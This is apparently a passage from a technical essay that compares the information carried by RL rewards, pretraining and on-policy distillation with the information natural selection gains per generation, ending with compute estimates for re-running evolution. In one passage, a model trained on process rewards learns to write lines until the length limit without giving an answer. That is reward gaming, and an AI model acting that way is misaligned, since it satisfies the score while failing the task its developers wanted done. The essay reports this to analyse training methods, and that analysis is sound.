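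Ord guesses that reinforcement learning has worked so well because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, he expects a model's gains on the tasks it trained on to predict less about its abilities on other tasks. He presents this as a hypothesis and doesn't measure it.

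### Most rewards carry less than one bit

A reward carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. Suppose the answer is a single token and the model's pass rate, its chance of giving the right one, is p. Showing it the right answer provides −log₂ p bits. Telling it whether its own attempt was right provides, on average, the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Pass rate p | Seeing the answer, −log₂ p | Right-or-wrong reward, H(p) | Ratio |
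|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits | 92,000 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 870 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.3 |

This is a loss in bits per sample, and long rollouts also reduce samples per FLOP. Bits per FLOP is the product of the two, so the losses multiply. At a pass rate of 0.00001, a rollout of 10,000 tokens yields 0.000000018 bits per token, about 55 million times less than text at 1 bit per token.

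On average, the right answer provides at least as much information as the reward, because comparing it with the model's own attempt shows whether that attempt was right. The last row seems to show otherwise because −log₂ p covers only the case in which the model's favoured answer is right, while H(p) also averages in the more surprising case in which it is wrong.

Low pass rates matter most if a model has to start from a very low one. Suppose that every tenfold improvement in pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, as the power laws for pretraining suggest. A model whose pass rate rises from 0.00001 to nearly 1 then spends four fifths of its compute below 0.1, where a reward carries at most a seventh as much information as the correct answer would. Nobody has shown that reinforcement learning follows the same power law, so four fifths is only an illustration.

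Low pass rates also make the updates erratic. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* points out that the gradient in GRPO vanishes if the attempts at a prompt are all right or all wrong. At a pass rate of 0.01, 16 attempts all fail 85% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.00001, a training step of 512 attempts contains no success 99.5% of the time, and when one occurs, that single rollout determines the entire update.

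This explains why developers pretrain first. Training on text can raise the pass rate from almost zero to a level where rewards become informative. Many developers also add an intermediate stage, called mid-training, on text that resembles the later tasks.

### How small a change is enough

If rewards carry so little information, a small number of parameters should be able to hold all of it. Thinking Machines tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which they chose over the Qwen models because those had extra mathematical data in their training. They used rank-1 LoRA, which trains one column and one row of numbers for each weight matrix and adds their product to it. This left 3 million parameters to train instead of 8 billion. On two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA reached the same accuracy as training the whole model.

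The rewards in the experiment could carry at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters. The limit is lower if each problem has a single right answer, because the 32 rewards for a problem can then show only which of the model's answers was right, or that none was. That leaves at most 33 possible outcomes per problem, or about 5 bits, which comes to about 50,000 bits for all 10,000 problems.

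In supervised learning, low-rank LoRA kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, and its rank determined how many steps that took. This would be expected if text fills the available parameters and rewards don't. Thinking Machines also predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million training episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information.

When Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, the model scored 91% on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and 83% when it learned by imitating worked solutions. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning. On six harder sets of problems, reinforcement learning with 196 parameters achieved 87% of the average improvement that came from training all 7.6 billion.

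These results depend on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tasks were mathematical. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and only had to learn a different style, such as writing longer solutions.

A small adapter's success doesn't prove that it works because the reward carries few bits. In a 2026 student project at Stanford, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with rewards given per answer, per reasoning step or per token. If the number of bits determines how many parameters training needs, per-token rewards should have required a higher rank. Across 54 runs, rank 1 matched full training with all three kinds of reward.

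Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the link between bits and capacity, but the runs were probably too short to show that. Each run used 1,600 rollouts of up to 1,536 tokens, or at most 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters, judging by the 3 million in one for Llama-3.1-8B, and could store about 2 million bits. Even the densest reward, at 1 bit per token, would have supplied at most 2.5 million bits, barely enough to fill the adapter.

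### Fewer bits about the right objective

The most direct reply to Ord's argument is that reinforcement learning works quickly in practice. Models can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and ten steps can bring a visible gain. Defenders of this view accept the count of bits but say that most of the bits in text concern the wrong objective. A reward measures success directly, whereas pretraining trains a model to predict every word, even though only a few words in a solution decide whether it succeeds.

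Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about imitation, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a solution contains one choice that matters, between two strategies, and one that doesn't, between "so" and "thus". The model picks each option half the time. The good strategy succeeds 75% of the time and the bad one 25%. The two options in each choice are scored as +1 and −1. Each successful rollout pushes the model towards the choices made in that rollout, and each failed one pushes it away from them, with a strength of 0.5 in both cases.

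The average push towards the good strategy is 0.25 per rollout, which adds up to 25 over 100 rollouts and 2,500 over 10,000. The pushes towards "so" and "thus" cancel on average, leaving a random remainder of about 5 after 100 rollouts and 50 after 10,000. If the model instead imitates a teacher who always uses the good strategy and always writes "thus", every example pushes equally hard towards both, and the push towards "thus" doesn't cancel however much data there is. If the solution has a thousand choices of wording, the model learns mostly wording.

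The example also shows that an update from a reward contains noise, although the reply sometimes implies otherwise. With a thousand irrelevant choices, the random movements left over after 100 rollouts combine to about 158, more than six times the useful movement. As with evolution strategies, this is tolerable only if the irrelevant movement does little harm.

Gernitis's runs with one reward per answer are the best evidence that a few bits can be enough. On average, they raised accuracy on held-out problems from 37.5% to 52%, although 1,600 rollouts with right-or-wrong rewards supply at most 1,600 bits. Before training, under somewhat different test conditions, the model had a 53.5% chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

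But reinforcement learning does not always produce such gains. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested models on diagnosing failures in GPU and language-model training. Training on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the score on the hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO without them raised it only to 0.314. Another 60 steps of GRPO after the demonstrations added 0.22 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, which probably left GRPO with few differences between attempts to learn from.

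Both sides can explain this result. The reply's advocates agree that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behaviour is within the model's reach. They dispute that a low count of bits makes it inefficient within that range, and the evidence favours them on this point.

### Learning from the model's own successes

The reply often includes the further claim that reinforcement learning outperforms ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts. Such fine-tuning computes a loss on every token, so it should do much better if loss density were decisive. If it does worse, the difference must come from the objective.

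The mathematics doesn't support this reading. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average policy gradient for a prompt is

E[R ∇ log π(y)] = p × E[∇ log π(y) | success]

The right-hand side is the gradient for imitating successful rollouts, multiplied by the pass rate. Imitating the model's own successes on fresh rollouts is therefore the simplest form of policy gradient. It also provides no more information per attempt than the reward does. At a pass rate of 0.00001, a success provides 16.6 bits but takes 100,000 attempts to find on average, so each attempt yields 0.00017 bits, slightly less than the reward in the table above.

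Any difference between the methods must come from the details of how each is run. Policy-gradient methods usually learn from failures too, which reduces noise, and they generate new rollouts after every update or two. Fine-tuning often makes many updates on the same batch, so the later updates use samples that no longer reflect the model's behaviour. It may also favour easy problems, as *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, eight attempts at each yield 7.2 and 0.8 successes on average, so nine tenths of the training examples come from the problem on which the model needs less training.

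*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), the most direct experiment comparing the two approaches, found that RAFT, which trains only on the model's own correct responses, was competitive with PPO and GRPO. GRPO's main advantage came from discarding problems on which every attempt had failed. RAFT also discards these problems, since they yield no correct responses to train on.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, shows that training a model on its own output can damage it, but doesn't establish the claim that imitating one's successes is worse than reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses sampled from the same model, and its ability to follow instructions fell at every practical learning rate. They suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so training on it moves the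 model away from where it started, and the errors build up. However, they didn't select the successful responses, so the training data gave no signal for improvement and could only add noise.

Published results therefore support the fast gains described in the reply, at least for some tasks. They also support the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitating someone else's solutions when very few parameters can change. The claim about a model's own successes is much weaker, but the argument about objectives doesn't depend on it.

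### Richer rewards

Developers can also try to get more information from each rollout, most simply by giving partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, and compared an exact-match reward with two rewards based on F1, a measure of word overlap. If the right answer is "14 March 1879" and the model writes "March 1879", all of the model's words are correct and they make up two thirds of the words in the right answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of these two fractions, 1 and 2/3, which is 0.8, while the exact-match reward is 0.

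Training raised the average share of exact matches from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. The exact-match reward did worst with every random seed, even though the test counted exact matches. This is probably because partial credit creates differences in reward within groups where every answer is wrong, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It also covers only one model, one training set and three seeds. In the hidden-number game, a reward for getting close had the opposite effect, so partial credit helps only if earning it leads towards the full answer.

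Process rewards score each step of a solution. In Gernitis's experiment, a second model judged whether each reasoning step seemed on the right track, without seeing the correct answer. Accuracy peaked at about 48% and then collapsed to zero within 80 training steps, at every LoRA rank and with full training. The method counted every line as a step and added up the scores of all later steps, so responses with more lines got larger updates. The model learned to keep writing lines until it reached the length limit, without giving an answer. Giving one reward per token, which is denser still, didn't cause a collapse, so the collapse came from how the method added up the scores.

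A value function estimates, partway through a rollout, how likely the rollout is to succeed. If the estimate falls from 60% to 10% after one line, that line probably contains the mistake. Because the value function is learned from rewards, it can't add new information about the task, but it can apply information from earlier rollouts to the current one. Value functions have helped language models little so far. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, PPO, which learns a value function, had almost the same average score on GSM8K as GRPO, which doesn't.

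*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) proposes assigning credit to tokens without a value function or a group of attempts. The method judges earlier tokens using what happened later in the rollout, so it needs only one rollout per prompt, an eighth as many as the GRPO runs in the comparison. Thinking Machines note that the limit of about one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients. A learner that also predicts what it will observe could learn from every observation, as people presumably do.

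Keeping the pass rate near one half also increases the information from each attempt. Self-play does this automatically, since a player wins about half its games against a copy of itself. Each result then carries 1 bit, compared with 0.08 bits against an opponent it beats 99% of the time. For tasks without an opponent, developers can choose problems of suitable difficulty. The RAFT study did a simple version of this by removing problems that the model always or never solved, which made training more stable.

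### On-policy distillation

The largest measured gains come from replacing the reward with a teacher's judgement of every token. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response and a stronger model computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for token t is

rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −3.3 bits. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is +0.7 bits. The student therefore learns which tokens led to its mistakes in situations it reaches itself, whereas copying the teacher's solutions shows it only situations the teacher reaches.

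The Qwen3 Technical Report compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. According to Thinking Machines Lab, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800, about a tenth as many.

In their own version, researchers at Thinking Machines Lab raised the score on the same test from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps, using 1.7×10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's compute. They estimate that fine-tuning on more of a teacher's solutions would have taken 9 times as much compute if the solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher still had to generate them. These ratios are less certain than the Qwen3 comparison because the researchers didn't run that fine-tuning to 70%, but extrapolated from 400,000 training prompts to 2 million.

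Another of their experiments comes closest to isolating the effect of signal density. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model. Both runs therefore had the same starting point and target. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps and distillation fewer than 10. Distillation also worked with smaller batches and shorter responses, so it used 50 to 100 times less compute.

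That is a large reduction, but much smaller than the difference in available bits. In a response of several thousand tokens, a reward on every token could carry thousands of times as much information as a single reward at the end. Most of the extra bits must have been redundant or irrelevant to the score. Ord's ratio therefore greatly overstates how much faster a model can learn from a dense signal when it already has a reasonable pass rate. The ratio may be more accurate at very low pass rates, which this experiment didn't test.

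The saving also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which took 70 steps of reinforcement learning to find the strategy that the student then copied. If that run takes 1 unit of compute and each distillation takes 1/50, one student requires 1.02 units in total, so there is no saving. A hundred students require 3 units, compared with 100 for separate reinforcement-learning runs. Thinking Machines Lab conclude that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies, and that passing on a known strategy takes little compute.

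But distillation depends on a suitable teacher. Gernitis's student scored 43% with a reward on every token and 52% with one reward per answer, after the same number of steps. Its teacher's solutions averaged 3,200 tokens, about twice the student's length limit, and the student was rewarded for resembling the teacher rather than for correct answers. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of later research, adds that the token-by-token comparison becomes brittle on long tasks. These are also the tasks where a single reward at the end provides the fewest bits per token.

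## How many bits natural selection gains per generation

The signal in natural selection is even sparser than a single reward at the end of a long rollout. An organism may live for decades, but selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. Estimates of how much information selection can add to a genome range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation.

### One gene and one bit

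Suppose a gene comes in two variants, or alleles, and half of a population carries each. Selection favours allele A until everyone carries it, which biologists call fixation. The probability that a randomly chosen individual carries A has then risen from 0.5 to 1. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If one individual in 1,024 had carried A at the start, fixation would have added 10 bits.

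The number of bits a gene gains per generation depends on the strength of selection. If carriers of allele A leave 20% more offspring, the ratio of A to the other allele grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation and goes from 1:1 to 99:1 in about 25 generations. The gene gains just under 0.04 bits per generation on average. If only carriers of A breed, the gene gains a full bit in one generation, but half the population leaves no offspring.

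### Limits of about one bit

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He showed that it accumulates in proportion to the substitution load, the fitness a population forgoes while a better allele replaces a worse one.

If allele A has frequency p and an advantage s, average fitness is s(1 − p) below the best, and this shortfall is the load in that generation. Since p grows by sp(1 − p) per generation, an increase of dp adds dp/p to the total load. From a starting frequency p₀ to fixation, the total is ln(1/p₀), regardless of the strength of selection. The information gained is log₂(1/p₀), so the load is proportional to it, at ln 2, or 0.69, per bit. Kimura estimated the load at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to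 a gain of 0.29 bits. He put the total gain since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, at about 10⁸ bits.

Robert Worden derived a similar limit in 1995 from the number of offspring. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates it as about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per mating pair. In a stable population, two of the N offspring survive to replace their parents. Keeping the best 2/N of the possibilities provides log₂(N/2) bits, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen.

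Worden measures bits in the phenotype, an organism's observable body and behaviour. If one species has equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members and another has only blue-eyed ones, the second has one more bit of what he calls genetic information in the phenotype. Halving the spread of body weights from ±10 kg to ±5 kg also adds one bit. The limit covers all of a species' traits combined and applies only to the long-run average, so evolution can sometimes be faster over short periods. For example, if a single gene had switched off a mole's eyes and left the other instructions intact, its descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

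Under this limit, Worden allots the brain a tenth of a bit per generation, or 10 million bits over 100 million generations of animal evolution. If that is right, the roughly 100,000 human generations of the past 2 million years added only 10,000 bits of brain design. The idea also reached writers on AI. Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the limit for a mammalian gene pool at 1 bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction.

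### MacKay's square root

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in a 1999 preprint and a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome has G positions, each in a good or a bad state, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then only the fitter half survives to breed.

If the G positions start at random, the number of good ones averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the upper half of a bell curve raises its mean by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the survivors average about 0.4√G more good positions than the population did before selection. For G = 100 million, that is a gain of about 4,000 in one generation.

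Without recombination, such gains would soon shrink, because the survivors are more alike and leave less variation for selection to act on. Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, restores most of that variation. A child of two good parents may inherit the strengths of both or of neither, so the next generation's fitness again varies by an amount of order √G, and selection can make another gain. MacKay found that a population with mutation alone gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain on the order of √G bits, where √G is 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits.

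### How far Worden's objections hold

Worden replied in 2022, after MacKay's death, that the model is irrelevant to any living species. One of his objections is that MacKay never properly defines the information he counts. A genome with G two-state positions always holds G bits of data, and only someone who already knew which states were good could count the good ones.

The objection is partly right, because a good position is not the same as a bit. Raising a position's probability of being good from 50% to 50.004% hardly changes its distribution. The table applies KL divergence to MacKay's model, with G = 100 million and a population so large that chance doesn't matter.

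| Generations of selection | Good positions gained | KL divergence from the random start | Average bits per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 |
| 100 | 310,000 | 2,800 bits | 28 |
| 25,000 (all positions good) | 50 million | 100 million bits | 4,000 |

The first generation gains 4,000 good positions but only half a bit. MacKay's rate still holds as an average over the whole run, because the population gains all 100 million bits in about 2.5√G generations. Without recombination or mutation, halving the population 100 times would leave the best 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original genotypes, a gain of exactly 100 bits, compared with 2,800 bits with recombination.

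Worden also objects to treating fitness as a sum. Cells get energy from a chain of reactions called the Krebs cycle, and every reaction needs a working enzyme, so fitness is at the very least a product of the enzymes' contributions. Whether a protein works depends on how it folds, which is a complicated function of its whole sequence.

The objection that fitness effects multiply rather than add matters little, because MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If each of 100 good enzymes multiplies fitness by 1.01, ranking by fitness is the same as counting good enzymes. Protein folding is a much better counterexample to MacKay's additive model, because a change that helps in one sequence can ruin another (an interaction called epistasis), and no sum over positions can reproduce such a ranking. Worden is also right that good alleles are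 usually rare and take many generations to appear. MacKay's calculation starts with every good state already present in half the population, so it mostly describes how fast selection can sort existing variation.

Worden illustrates his case with a trait, such as a new sense organ, that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. Chance would produce it in about one individual in 10¹², so it has to evolve in steps. He assumes ten steps of 4 bits, each worth 2% in fitness. The right variant for each step is present in one individual in 16 and takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten steps therefore gain 40 bits in about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. Worden cannot think of a way that sex could speed up the spread.

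But sex allows many variants to spread at once. If the ten improvements were independent, recombination could combine them in the same descendants while all ten were still spreading, and the population would gain 40 bits in about 130 generations. A thousand independent improvements would give about 30 bits per generation.

A species could have enough offspring for this, because even its fittest members would not be far above average. At the halfway point, the number of improvements per individual would have a standard deviation of about 16, so the fittest member of a population of 1,000 would have less than three times the average fitness. A load calculated in Kimura's way instead compares the average with an individual that has all thousand improvements. That individual would have some 20,000 times the average fitness, but it doesn't exist. Worden's example therefore holds for improvements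 that only work in sequence, but not for independent ones.

### A ceiling that rises with population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a limit that doesn't assume additive fitness. They define information as the KL divergence between the probability distribution under selection and the one under neutral evolution, where mutation and chance act without selection. If selection fixes n positions of a DNA sequence at particular bases and leaves the rest to chance, the sequence holds 2n bits, because each position has four possible bases.

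They apply this definition at three levels. The population level describes the frequencies of all the genotypes, the genotype level describes a randomly sampled genome, and the phenotype level describes any trait of interest. Each level contains at most as much information as the one before it. For example, selection might reduce a population's diversity without changing which genotypes are common on average, or change DNA in ways that don't affect the trait.

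The definition also answers another of Worden's objections. MacKay's model has only about G levels of fitness, and Worden argues that the genome can therefore encode only about log₂ G bits about the phenotype unless a vast number of phenotypes happen to be equally fit. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population with 1,000 genes and a trait equal to the number of good alleles. The trait had 1,001 possible values, which take 10 bits to tell apart, yet selection kept 88 bits of information in it, because the values that selection maintained would hardly ever arise by chance alone.

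To derive the limit, Hledík and colleagues treat each new generation as a series of random draws of parents. Neutral evolution draws genotype g with a probability equal to its frequency x_g. Selection multiplies this by the relative fitness w_g, which averages 1 over the population. The KL divergence between the two ways of drawing one parent is

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

and this is their cost of selection. If everyone is equally fit, C is 0. If half the population breeds and the other half doesn't, w is 2 for the breeders and C is 0.5 × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For weak selection, C is approximately the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2. This agrees with a theorem in Baez's *information geometry 16*, by which the square of a population's learning rate equals its variance in fitness.

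A population of N takes kN draws to replace itself, where k is 1 for asexual species and 2 if selection acts on both parents. The draws are independent, so selection steers the whole generation by kNC bits. Some of this steering only changes the route by which a population reaches its final state, so the information gained can't exceed the total:

gain per generation ≤ kN × (average C)

If each offspring has two parents and only the fitter half of the population breeds, natural selection can gain at most 2N bits per generation in a population of size N. MacKay's average of 4,000 bits per generation therefore requires a population of at least 2,000.

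### Why the older limits were stricter

The older limits allowed roughly one bit per unit of cost, and this one allows N times as much. Hledík and colleagues explain the difference with a single new allele in a population of 100. Chance alone would fix it with probability 1/100. If selection raises that probability to ψ, the information gained once the allele is fixed or lost is

ψ log₂(100ψ) + (1 − ψ) log₂(100(1 − ψ)/99)

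To make fixation certain, selection must let only the one carrier breed. This gains log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6 bits, or one bit per unit of cost. Doubling the allele's chances from 1% to 2% gains only 0.006 bits, but the cost is far lower, and as selection gets weaker, the gain approaches 100 bits per unit of cost. Under weak selection, the allele spreads mostly by chance, and selection only changes the odds. Strong selection drives the allele all the way to fixation, and part of its cost goes to making the allele spread faster, which doesn't affect the outcome. Kimura and Worden left out chance fluctuations, so every allele in their calculations spread by selection alone, at the higher cost per bit.

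The new limit may be far above what real populations achieve. For an effective population of 10,000, as in humans, and a cost of 0.03, it allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome, which has a capacity of about 6 billion bits, in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues say this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier adaptation.

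Selection is needed to preserve information as well as add it, because mutation keeps damaging it. Hledík and colleagues also simulated a gene that adapts under constant mutation. The gene eventually stopped gaining information, but selection still had to remove harmful copies. Yudkowsky argues that most selection in mammals goes into this kind of maintenance. His post uses an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, which means one mistake on average for every 100 million bases copied.

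Maintaining information also has a lower cost if selection is weak and spread over many genes. For a mutation rate μ and population size N, strong selection maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost, while weak selection can maintain N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)). In the simulation with 1,000 genes and a population of 40, selection kept each good allele at a frequency of about two thirds, compared with the half expected by chance. Each gene held 0.088 bits, and maintaining all 88 bits had a cost of 0.0012 per generation. By the formula for strong selection, the cost would have been about 50 times as high.

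In a simulation with 10,000 genes, a population without recombination held less information at every level of cost than one with it. Even with recombination, the genes began to interfere with one another once the cost reached about 0.1. So MacKay was right that sex can raise the limit far above one bit, and Worden's limit fairly describes strong selection on one thing at a time. The theory doesn't settle which is closer to the history of any real species.

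### Why counting selected sites can fail

One could estimate how many bits natural selection gains per generation by measuring how much information a genome has accumulated and dividing by the number of generations. Selection tends to remove mutations at positions that matter, so one could count these positions and assign two bits to each. According to *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025), at least 7% of the human genome is under such purifying selection, which would amount to 49 megabytes, or about 80 English books.

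In a refined version, a partly constrained position counts for between 0 and 2 bits. *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (Adami, 2011) calculates the information at a position by subtracting the entropy of the bases observed there from the maximum of 2 bits. At position 28 of a gene for transfer RNA, a molecule that helps cells build proteins, 33 sequences from the bacterium *E. coli* have an entropy of 1.765 bits, which leaves 0.235 bits of information.

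Interactions between positions can make such a count too low. Position 42 of the same molecule pairs with position 28, and in these sequences the base at either position determines the base at the other. Counting the two positions separately gives 0.47 bits. As a pair, they have a maximum entropy of 4 bits and an actual entropy of 1.765 bits, so they hold 2.235 bits.

Peck and Waxman show that a count of bits can also be far too high. They use the NK model, in which a population starts from a random genotype and accepts beneficial mutations until no single change would improve the genotype. If the positions don't interact, about three quarters of them change, and the population reaches the best possible genotype. For a genome of 5 million positions, the count of 10 million bits is then correct.

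At the other extreme, changing any one position alters the effect of changes at all the others. A population with a genome of L positions then stops improving after about ln(3L − 1) beneficial mutations, or about 17 when L is 5 million. Only one position in 300,000 has changed, and the rest are as random as they were at the start. But every further mutation is harmful, so all the positions are under purifying selection, and counting them still gives 10 million bits.

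KL divergence gives a far lower figure. A random genotype has a 1 in 3L + 1 chance of being fitter than all 3L of its neighbours, so reaching any such peak represents log₂(15,000,001), or about 24 bits. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a population reaches some peaks more often than others. This extreme is no more realistic than MacKay's purely additive fitness, but it shows that we can't calculate how much information selection has supplied from the number of selected sites alone.

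Peck and Waxman propose measuring "reproductive information" instead, which is how much our uncertainty about an organism's characteristics falls when we apply the theory of natural selection to the fitnesses of all possible types. Researchers could estimate it from visible traits as well as genes. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (Carvajal-Rodríguez, 2024) uses the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. When a gene goes from a 50:50 mix to 60:40, the Jeffreys divergence is about twice the KL divergence. When a gene goes to fixation, the Jeffreys divergence is infinite because the lost allele has a probability of zero. The figure of one bit for the one-gene example therefore depends on which measure is used.

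### Bits per generation and bits per gradient step

A generation updates a population, so its natural counterpart in training is one update to a network's parameters. The table uses a hypothetical species with 10,000 offspring per generation, half of which survive to breed. For reinforcement learning, it uses DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step, and for next-token prediction, a batch of a million tokens, counted at 1 bit each.

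| Process | Evaluations per update | Bits per update | Bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection at Worden's limit | 10,000 lives | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Selection in MacKay's model, on average | 10,000 lives | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| Selection at the ceiling of Hledík and colleagues | 10,000 lives | 20,000 | 2 |
| Policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards | 512 rollouts | at most 512 | at most 1 |
| Next-token prediction | 1,000,000 tokens | about 1,000,000 | about 1 |

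Selection gains fewer bits per update than the policy gradient at Worden's limit, but more in MacKay's model. However, an update with more evaluations has more chances to gain information. If the population doubled, Worden's limit would stay at 1 bit per generation, so the limit per life would halve. The ceiling of Hledík and colleagues would double, leaving the ceiling per life unchanged. They note that population size is itself a measure of the resources required in artificial selection and genetic algorithms, because someone has to raise or score each plant, animal or candidate solution.

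The rows also use different kinds of bit. The training figures are limits on how much information the signal can carry, while the selection figures measure how far the outcome has moved from what chance would produce, as optimisation power does. The ceiling for selection can therefore reach 2 bits per life, even though knowing whether an individual bred gives at most one bit.

Even if the bits were comparable, the compute needed for each evaluation could reverse the ranking. Training a language model with 8 billion parameters takes 4.8×10¹⁰ FLOP per token and gains about 1 bit per token. A genetic algorithm that scores 10,000 candidates per generation at 10⁹ FLOP each would gain about 19 times as many bits per FLOP at MacKay's rate, but only about 1/200 as many at Worden's limit. If each candidate took 10¹² FLOP to score, the genetic algorithm would gain fewer bits per FLOP than the language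 model at either rate.

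## What it would cost to repeat evolution

In biological evolution, each evaluation is an animal's life. A computer running a comparable search would have to simulate at least the animals' brains. Several researchers have estimated how many operations it would take to do this for every animal since the first neurons, in order to learn how much compute would be enough to find human-level intelligence without understanding how minds work.

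### The evolution anchor

The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI is transformative AI, which could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra compared the compute needed to train TAI with six biological quantities, or anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation in animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Cotra estimated it by multiplying three rough guesses.

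Neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, when animals diverged from other complex life. That is 1.9×10¹⁶ seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶. For the number of animals alive at any one time, she uses nematodes, tiny worms that number between 10²⁰ and 10²² today, and takes 10²¹. She assumes that each performs 10,000 FLOP per second. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so this allows slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. The total is

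10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

People add little to this total because there were no people for nearly all of the 600 million years. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain, today's seven billion or so people perform 7×10²⁴ FLOP per second, close to the nematodes' 10²⁵.

In 2020, the largest training runs took about 10²³ FLOP, so the anchor was 10¹⁸ times larger. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch that put the growth in compute for such runs at 3.6-fold a year. Extrapolating from 2020 at that rate gives about 2×10²⁶ FLOP for the largest runs in 2026. The anchor would still be about 500 trillion times larger, and the animals in Cotra's estimate perform 2×10²⁶ FLOP every 20 seconds.

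### How much detail a neuron needs

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computation needed to repeat evolution by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second in a very simple model and 1.2 million in an electrically realistic one. Models that lump neurons together might need only 1 to 10 per neuron, while the most detailed ones need 10⁹ to 10¹⁰. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second.

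This range is in FLOP per second. A year has about 3×10⁷ seconds, so the total for a year is 3×10³⁸ to 3×10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end of the range seems too low for the stated inputs. At 1 FLOP per second per neuron, simulating 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 10³⁴ FLOP per second, a thousand times the published figure.

| Estimate | FLOP per second of evolution | Seconds of evolution | Total FLOP |
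|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as published | 10²² | 3×10¹⁶ | 3×10³⁸ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end recalculated | 10²⁵ | 3×10¹⁶ | 3×10⁴¹ |
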